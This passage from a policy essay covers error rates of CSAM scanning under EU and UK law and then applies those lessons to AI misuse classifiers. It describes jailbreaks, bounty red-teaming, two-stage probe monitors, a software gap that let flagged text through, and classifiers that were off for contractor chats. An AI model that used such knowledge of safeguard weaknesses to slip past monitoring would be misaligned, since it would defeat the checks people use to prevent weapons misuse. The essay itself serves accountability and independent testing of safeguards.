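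The claim about repurposing is wrong for hash matching, because the software compares fingerprints and will find a protest poster as readily as an abuse image once its fingerprint is on the list. The claim is more plausible for a classifier, which someone would have to retrain. The point about Pegasus is also unconvincing, because spyware is expensive and its operators choose their targets, while a scanner built into a messaging app reaches every user at almost no extra cost. The legal safeguards are a better answer, as are cryptographic proofs that named organisations have approved every entry on a list. But a later parliament can repeal a safeguard more easily than it can persuade companies to build a scanner from scratch, which is the best reason not to build one.

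Researchers also argue that determined offenders would switch to another app, so scanning would mostly affect everyone else. This is true of careful offenders, but Meta acted on 1.5 million items in the EU in 2024 even though it openly announces that it scans for CSAM. Even if many of those items were memes, a lot of people evidently share illegal material on services that openly scan for it.

Child Safety in Europe expresses hope that newer cryptography will end the dispute. One example is homomorphic encryption, which lets a server calculate with data it can't read. Such methods could hide the pictures a scanner doesn't flag, but they would still have to reveal the flagged ones to someone, so the false positive rate would matter as much as before.

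### Europe's temporary law

In December 2020, a change in EU telecommunications law extended the confidentiality rules for phone calls and texts to messaging apps and webmail, which made voluntary scanning legally doubtful. The EU's interim regulation was introduced to fix this by exempting voluntary scanning from those rules, but the exemption didn't take effect until 3 August 2021. In the meantime, Facebook stopped scanning messages in the EU, and Child Safety in Europe reports that the amount of CSAM found and removed fell by 58%. That figure doesn't measure how many of the missing reports would have helped a child.

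Lawmakers extended the regulation once, to 3 April 2026, and the Commission proposed extending it by another two years. In March 2026 the European Parliament asked for a much narrower exemption, and two rounds of talks with the member states failed, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Eucrim's *CSAM Regulation* reports that the Parliament rejected the extension on 26 March by 311 votes to 228. The regulation lapsed a week later.

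*Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (Meister, 2026) reports that large companies kept scanning after the lapse, which Meister considers illegal. NCMEC's annual figures for 2026 don't exist yet, and if most companies never stopped scanning, those figures will reveal little about what happens to reports when scanning stops.

In June the presidency of the Council of the EU suggested that governments adopt their own position even though the Parliament had rejected the proposal, a step the Council acknowledged would be unprecedented. The proposal would then go to a second reading, where the Parliament can reject a text only with a majority of all its members, not just of those who vote. The renewal, which leaves out encrypted messages, passed in July. The Swedish activist Alexandersson (2026) notes in the blog post *Chat Control 2* that companies must publish their numbers of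 hits and false positives from 1 February 2027, and that the Commission's evaluation is due a year later.

### Europe's permanent law

The Commission proposed the CSA Regulation on 11 May 2022. The draft would have let authorities order services to search for known material, new material and grooming. Child Safety in Europe stresses that the draft contained no provision on encryption and required no particular technology. But in practice, an encrypted service that received an order could have complied only by scanning on users' devices or weakening its encryption.

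Both lawmaking bodies have since moved away from that plan. In November 2023 the Parliament voted to keep mandatory orders but aim them at suspects, require a judge's approval, and exempt encrypted messages. The Council, which represents the member states, did not agree on a position until 26 November 2025. Its position drops mandatory orders and makes voluntary scanning permanent. The Parliament, the Council and the Commission have been negotiating since December 2025 in meetings called trilogues.

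The negotiators "provisionally agreed" to exclude encrypted content, according to Meister. The Council of the EU described the compromise differently in June, saying that the law covers encrypted services but creates no obligation to decrypt data or create access to it. An encrypted service might then have to assess the risk of abuse and take measures against it, without being required to read messages.

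The German bar association warns that a new proposal from Ireland, which holds the Council's presidency, would remove the explicit protection of encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning (Reuter, 2026, *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*). A company could then choose to scan on its users' devices without a government order, and users who wanted to avoid the scanning would have to change apps.

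The institutions disagree most about unencrypted messages. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* reports that at least nine governments want companies to be free to search for known material, new material and grooming, and that France and Hungary refuse to give up searches for grooming. Other governments would exclude grooming or allow searches only for known material. The Parliament insists on limiting searches to known material and specific users, with a judge's approval, according to Rudl's *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (2026). The Council's presidency says it has no mandate to accept such targeted orders for private messages, according to Alexandersson's account of the sixth trilogue, *Chat Control 2* (2026).

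An invented example shows how these positions would affect errors. A service has 10 million users. Of these, 5,000 share abuse material, and half of those 5,000 share at least some known images. In a year, a classifier finds 80% of the offenders it checks and wrongly flags 1% of innocent users. Hash matching finds everyone who shares known images and wrongly flags one innocent user in 100,000. Police have 2,000 suspects, half of whom are guilty.

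| Rule | Offenders found | Innocent users flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, all users | 4,000 | 99,950 | 4% |
| Hash matching, all users | 2,500 | 100 | 96% |
| Classifier, suspects only | 800 | 10 | 99% |
| Hash matching, suspects only | 500 | Almost none | Nearly 100% |

Restricting the search to known material prevents 99.9% of the false flags but misses 1,500 offenders. Restricting it to suspects as well misses another 2,000 offenders and prevents only the last 100 false flags. The Council similarly fears that less abuse material would be found than today if searches targeted individuals, according to *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (Rudl, 2026).

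If hash matching is as accurate as in this example, requiring individual suspicion does little to reduce errors, so the Parliament has to justify that requirement on privacy grounds. Under the second rule, software searches the messages of 10 million people, nearly all of them innocent, to find 2,500 offenders. The German bar association makes this argument, saying that companies can't make it lawful to search everyone without suspicion by doing so voluntarily. Meister reports that the Council's own lawyers also consider a general search of private communications unlawful. For new material and grooming, the Parliament can cite both privacy and the need to reduce errors.

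One proposed compromise would require companies to submit "search plans" before scanning private content. These would apparently describe the technology and the safeguards against mistakes. According to Rudl, Germany's negotiators did not understand the term and opposed the idea. The proposal resembles Wilde's call for a validation plan registered in advance, and search plans would be worth requiring if they had to state how a company will measure its errors.

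Two less disputed provisions would affect people whom the software wrongly flags. According to the Council of the EU, the planned EU agency would neither keep nor forward "manifestly unfounded" reports, which should stop some mistakes before they reach the police. Companies would also have to wait six months before telling users about a report. The delay would give investigators time to act, but it would also keep innocent users from correcting a mistake during the months when it does the most harm.

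The institutions hoped to finish negotiations at a trilogue on 8 December 2026. Ambassadors of the member states met on 2 December to discuss their position, and Reuter wrote that day that a deal was far from certain. The institutions had not announced a deal by 5 December. One outcome under discussion would combine permanent voluntary scanning with broader mandatory orders, giving each side the instrument it wants but subjecting users to both. If the talks fail, voluntary scanning of unencrypted messages remains legal until April 2028.

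### Britain's unused power

Britain has already passed a law like the one the Commission proposed in 2022. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, Ofcom can order a service to use accredited detection technology on private messages as well as public posts, or to make its best efforts to develop such technology. The Act makes no exception for end-to-end encryption. Before it passed, WhatsApp and Signal said they would rather leave Britain than weaken their encryption. A minister then told Parliament that Ofcom would issue an order only where scanning was technically feasible and met minimum standards of accuracy.

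That statement postponed the dispute without changing the law. Ofcom's ordinary codes of practice can't recommend scanning private messages, so Ofcom can require an encrypted service to scan them only by sending it an individual order. Ofcom must first obtain an expert's report on the service and consider whether the order is necessary and proportionate, including its effect on privacy.

The government removed one formal obstacle when it published the accuracy standards in September 2026. Ofcom still needs an accredited product before it can require anyone to use it, and it does not appear to have sent an order to any encrypted service. Ofcom advised the government not to require independent performance tests for now. If the standards follow that advice, Ofcom could one day order a company to install a scanner on millions of phones when only the developer has measured how often the scanner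 is wrong.

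## Lessons for AI safety classifiers that cannot be openly inspected

AI companies also use classifiers to detect misuse of their own models. Chatbots are usually trained to refuse to help with something like a nerve agent, but some people find wordings, known as jailbreaks, that make them answer anyway. So companies add a separate classifier that reads the question, the answer or both, and blocks the answer if it looks like help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Some companies do the same for cyberattacks.

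AI safety classifiers are hard to check for much the same reasons as detectors of child sexual abuse. A realistic test contains dangerous questions, and its marking scheme contains dangerous answers, so nobody can safely publish it. The company that sells the model is usually the one that counts the classifier's errors. Real attempts to build a weapon are also very rare among ordinary conversations. If one query in a million is a real attempt, and a classifier catches every one while refusing 0.05% of all queries, only one refusal in 500 is correct.

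### What the companies disclose

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version of a classifier system designed by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The design starts from a "constitution", a written list of what to allow (such as explaining high-school chemistry) and what to block (such as acquiring restricted chemicals). A language model writes example conversations of both kinds, and the classifiers are trained on them. One classifier checks the user's input, and another checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it midway.

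The classifiers increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7% and raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. That increase was about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, so the true increase could plausibly be from 0.2 to 0.6 points. With the classifiers, the system refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds held back from training, compared with 14% without them.

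Anthropic also invited 405 people to attack an earlier prototype, which refused far more harmless requests, for rewards of up to $15,000. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and nobody got answers to all ten test questions with at least half the detail that an unguarded model gives. The 3,000 hours and the 0.38 points come from different classifiers, so it would be misleading to present them together as results for a single system.

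*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses 3.5% of the computing power of its predecessor. A probe, a small calculation on the model's internal activity, checks every conversation and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. Anthropic ran the system silently on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month from 1 December 2025, and it flagged 0.05% of queries.

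This is about a third lower than the 0.073% of production traffic that the older design refused when the researchers rebuilt it. The paper's comparison with the earlier 0.38% suggests a nearly eightfold improvement, but it is not like for like. Two intermediate designs refused even less, at 0.038% and 0.036%.

The evidence that the new system is more robust is also weaker than it looks. Attackers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the new system and 13 in 695,000 attempts on the older one. If the two were equally robust, a result at least this favourable to the new one would occur about 15% of the time.

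Companies publish safety reports called system cards with new models, and two of these describe safeguards in more recent products. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a similar two-stage system against cyberattacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fast classifier that recognises the topic, followed by a reasoning model that decides whether to block the answer. OpenAI's public text on these safeguards summarises an internal report and leaves out the details that could help attackers. Sharma and colleagues also left out some details of their method for security reasons.

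| Source | Harmless requests refused | Dangerous requests stopped | Who tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | 0.38 points more than before, on real traffic | Over 95% of jailbreak attempts | Anthropic; paid outsiders attacked a prototype |
| Cunningham and colleagues | At most 0.05% of real traffic | All but one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts | Paid outsiders; government testers on some versions |
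| Anthropic, September 2026 | Fewer than Fable 5 at launch, more than Opus 5 | The classifiers "fully saturate" the company's test | Mostly Anthropic; three outside organisations |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | 4.7% of an outside group's harmless requests | 82.9% of that group's dangerous requests | OpenAI; the outside group; four private firms |

OpenAI's 4.7% is a share of biology questions chosen to test the boundary, while Anthropic's 0.05% is a share of everything people asked, so the gap is not evidence that OpenAI's classifiers are a hundred times worse.

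### Publish the denominator with every rate

Companies scanning for child abuse in the EU calculated their error ratios from different totals, and LinkedIn divided zero by zero. AI companies leave similar gaps in their reporting. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with a classifier that sent almost all biology questions to a less capable model, because it considered a missed weapons request potentially catastrophic. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a retrained classifier reduced these diversions by about 85%, but does not give the starting rate. The new classifier would divert 0.3% of conversations if the old one diverted 2%, but 3% if the old one diverted 20%. A 3% rate would still affect many people with ordinary medical questions, such as those about their blood tests.

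An overall rate can also hide errors that fall mostly on one group of users. If biologists send 1% of all queries and receive all the refusals, an overall refusal rate of 0.05% means the classifier refuses one in 20 of their queries. This worry is realistic because Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the larger classifiers did.

A reported rate also needs a description of its denominator. After security incidents involving its models, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and reported three incidents, or about one per 47,000 runs. If only 1,000 of those runs gave a model any opportunity to cause an incident, the relevant rate would be about one in 333. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked which models, dates and types of test the runs covered.

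AI companies could safely publish the same totals as services that scan for abuse images, with separate figures for biology, chemistry and computer security.

### Separate the classifier's errors from the system's

In the German cases of hijacked accounts, the pictures did show abuse, but the reports named innocent people. The largest lapse that Anthropic has disclosed in its biological safeguards was not a classifier's mistake either, because the classifiers did not run on 133 million contractor chats between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

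The harm was probably small, because contractors are presumably less likely than the general public to be looking for a weapon. But no test of the classifier would have revealed the problem. If a classifier catches 95% of the dangerous requests it reads, and reads 90% of the traffic, the system catches only 85.5% of all dangerous requests.

Sharma and colleagues report a smaller example, in which one participant seemed to have found a jailbreak that worked on every question. The classifier had in fact flagged the answers, but faulty software kept sending text for a moment afterwards. OpenAI believes, based on later tests, that its normal production safeguards would have prevented what it calls the Hugging Face incident, which exposed weaknesses in its controls on training and evaluation. If so, the safeguards worked but were not in the right place.

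Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. The company could supplement these controls by training its classifier to flag a harmless nonsense phrase and sending that phrase through each product and contractor tool every day. A normal answer to the phrase would show that the classifier wasn't running in that product or tool. The company could then publish the classifier's error rate and the share of traffic that passed through it.

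### Let someone else hold the test

Thorn's accuracy figures appear to come from its own tests, on images that nobody outside Thorn could describe. OpenAI's card shows that an outside test can add evidence. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, wrote its own dangerous and harmless requests and ran them on GPT-6 Astra with the model's safeguards on.

| SecureBio's test | GPT-5.6 Sol (older) | GPT-6 Astra |
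|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests answered | 33.8% | 17.1% |
| Harmless requests refused | 1.0% | 4.7% |

The newer system missed about half as many dangerous requests but refused nearly five times as many harmless ones. This looks much like the effect of moving a threshold, although the model also changed.

The model did better in OpenAI's own biology tests than in SecureBio's, even without the additional monitors. It responded safely to 99.8% of prompts in the most severe category and 97.0% of dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and dangerous uses. SecureBio's lower score does not prove these figures wrong, because OpenAI counted safe responses while SecureBio counted refusals, and an answer to a dangerous question can be vague enough to be safe. The two organisations also drew their own lines between dangerous and harmless. A reader who saw only OpenAI's figures could not tell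 how much the result depends on where that line is.

An outside examiner who keeps the test set and returns only the totals also prevents a developer from tuning a system to it, even innocently. Cunningham and colleagues combined the scores of two classifiers, chose the weights that worked best on their test set, and reported results on the same set. The effect was probably small, because equal weights did almost as well.

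Anthropic's classifiers do so well on the company's test of harmful cyber requests that the test can no longer distinguish a good classifier from a better one. An outside examiner would need to write harder test cases regularly and stop using those the developer has seen.

### Plan how to estimate misses before launch

Yubo's precision of 87% did not show how much grooming it had missed. Similarly, an AI company that publishes only a refusal rate does not show how many harmful requests it missed.

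Anthropic's 2025 safeguards plan contains several of the right tools. Fast classifiers block requests as they arrive, slower and more powerful ones search past conversations for jailbreaks, and a bounty programme pays outsiders to report jailbreaks. The slower classifiers can catch what the fast ones missed, but only if they don't share their blind spots.

The two-stage design also makes random checks easier. The probe in the 2026 paper passes about 55,000 of every million queries to the larger classifier, and the system refuses 500. That leaves 54,500 queries that the probe flagged but the system allowed, and 945,000 that the probe never flagged. If a company randomly checks 10,000 from each group and finds nothing dangerous, then by the rule of three, up to 16 dangerous queries could remain in the smaller group and about 280 in the larger one. A language model can do much of the reading.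 Anthropic already uses one to grade samples of cybersecurity traffic, with a method meant to protect users' privacy.

But if real attempts are as rare as one in a million, these limits are far too loose to be reassuring. The company would also need planted attempts by testers whom its monitoring staff don't know about.

Investigations provide another estimate of a classifier's recall. Between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic found people using its models for research that could have led to biological weapons, according to WDBO, an American radio station. Suppose investigators find 20 such accounts through outside tips, and the classifier had already flagged 15 of them. Its recall on that group is 75%, though with so few cases the true figure could be from about 51% to 91%.

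The plan should also define in advance what counts as a miss. Trajectory Labs, one of the firms that tested Fable 5.1, reported 11 candidate failures. Anthropic read the transcripts and concluded that its policy allowed one, and that in the other ten the guarded model had not produced a working attack by itself. That reading may well be right, but the company whose product was being tested made it after seeing the results.

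A company also should not rely on one group of attackers to test its classifiers. In Anthropic's bounty programme, nobody found a universal jailbreak for an intermediate version of the classifiers, but experts outside the programme found some with considerable effort and automated tools.

### Match the consequence to the certainty

Google closed two fathers' accounts over medical photographs and kept them closed after police cleared both men. Most flags on AI queries have much milder consequences. Fable 5, for example, passes a flagged question to a weaker model, so a student with a harmless biology question still gets an answer, usually a good one.

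This lets the company set a much lower threshold. In an invented example, a missed weapons request does 10,000 units of harm, an unnecessary model switch does one, and a wrongful ban does 1,000. By the rule described earlier, the company should switch models when the probability of danger exceeds 0.01%, but ban the user only when it exceeds about 9%. Small harms still add up across all the nurses and biology teachers who use the product, so the company has good reason to keep improving the classifier.

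OpenAI uses a graded system of this kind. One safeguard pauses the text when activity inside the model suggests that a harmful answer is coming, and a separate check decides whether to let it continue, so a false alarm causes only a short delay. OpenAI can also monitor accounts more closely, restrict sensitive subjects, invite users to apply for vetted access or, in more serious cases, ban them. It acknowledges in its card that action against accounts is "a coarse tool" and may affect people doing valuable defensive work.

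Anthropic also bans accounts it links to a cluster of biological misuse and uses what its investigators learn to improve detection, according to the company, as quoted in The National (2026). A researcher banned this way needs an explanation and a way to appeal as much as the fathers did.

A classifier's response to a flagged request should be visible to the user, even when it is mild. According to a passage quoted in Hacker News' *System Card*, Fable 5 originally had a safeguard that would make it less effective at helping to develop advanced language models, without the user's knowledge. Anthropic later replaced it with a switch to another model, as it does for other flagged requests. When a safeguard is hidden, a false positive looks like a poor answer, so the user doesn't complain about the safeguard and the company loses one of its few sources of information about mistakes.

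### Where the comparison fails

AI classifiers have no counterpart to a hash list. A model can phrase the same instructions in countless ways, so a list of known dangerous answers would not catch most misuse. OpenAI reruns old jailbreaks against each new system, but this only shows that it has fixed the weaknesses it knows about. AI companies must therefore depend on the less reliable kind of detection from the start.

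The consequences of errors also differ. A refused answer is usually an annoyance, while a report to the police can lead strangers to search a family's photographs. Missing a request for help with a biological weapon could, at worst, contribute to a very large number of deaths. Both differences are reasons for an AI safety classifier to flag more readily than a child-abuse detector. False positives still matter, though, because some refusals do real damage. Scientists developing captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A cautious classifier might well have blocked questions about that work.

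AI safety classifiers are easier to test than CSAM detectors, mainly because people can write dangerous prompts without harming anyone, which is not true of abuse images. Anthropic writes requests related to child sexual abuse, in several languages, to test whether its models refuse them. If a test set leaks, experts can write another. The test sets still need protection, especially the correct answers, but many more people could hold them than could lawfully hold CSAM. AI companies therefore have a weaker excuse for the lack of independent tests.

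However, nobody can be sure that invented prompts resemble real attempts to build a weapon with a chatbot, because so few attempts have been confirmed. Police have confirmed huge numbers of real abuse images, which developers can use as a guide to what offenders share. A weapons classifier might score 99% on prompts written by well-meaning biologists and do much worse against someone who writes differently and has a real plan.

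### Outside scrutiny

Anyone with an account can check for false refusals. Richter (2026), in *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization*, put 73 harmless science questions to models from four companies and found some apparent false refusals by Claude. A test of this size can reveal a problem but can't rule one out, because a system that refused 1% of such questions would still answer all 73 almost half the time. Outside testers may also find it hard to tell whether the model or a classifier refused.

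A developer can go further and publish the classifier itself, as *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) does. Its constitution sets out what to block and what to preserve, such as journalism and support for victims. A university could test the classifier on any questions it chose, but attackers could also practise evading it indefinitely. Publishing only the constitution, as Sharma and colleagues did, avoids most of that risk and still lets outsiders argue about what the company has chosen to block and allow.

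Government evaluators can test classifiers that stay secret. Britain's AISI, its American counterpart CAISI and the research organisation FAR.AI attacked various versions of Anthropic's new system. But the robustness rates in the paper come from Anthropic's own programme. If the two agencies published even a short statement of how long they tried, what access they had and whether they succeeded, readers could compare the company's figures with an independent result.

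OpenAI gave four private firms access that ordinary users don't have, including information about which stage of the safeguards had blocked a request. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. The firms had worked with the company on earlier launches, which probably made them better attackers but less independent.

Companies can also let outside reviewers read material withheld from the public. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report on automated research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* reports that its reviewers saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. The reviewers tried to mark where their conclusions relied on this material. The same arrangement would suit OpenAI's internal report on its safeguards. It could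 show whether the public summary is fair, though it would not produce an error rate. Without such a check, readers have to assume that the company isn't silently leaving out the worst, an assumption the blogger thezvi makes explicit in *Anthropic Risk Report* when praising how much Anthropic reveals.

A secure test environment would address the remaining mistrust between examiner and company. The examiner would load the questions into a sealed computer, the company would load the classifier, and only the totals would come out, so the company couldn't train on the questions and the examiner couldn't copy the classifier. The rules would have to limit the number of runs, to keep anyone from using repeated tests to search for weaknesses, and settle in advance who labels the questions as dangerous or harmless.

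The examiner would still need to know that the company uses the tested classifier for its customers. Anthropic substantially changed Fable 5's biology classifier within weeks, so a test of the first version would soon have been out of date. Cryptographic attestation could help. The company publishes a hash of the classifier that the examiner tested, and a security chip in each server signs a hash of the program the server is running. If the two hashes match, the server is running the tested classifier.

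Attestation appears to be the least tried of these proposals for AI classifiers. A chip can confirm that a server is running the right classifier, but not that every conversation passes through that server, so attestation alone would not have revealed the 133 million contractor chats.
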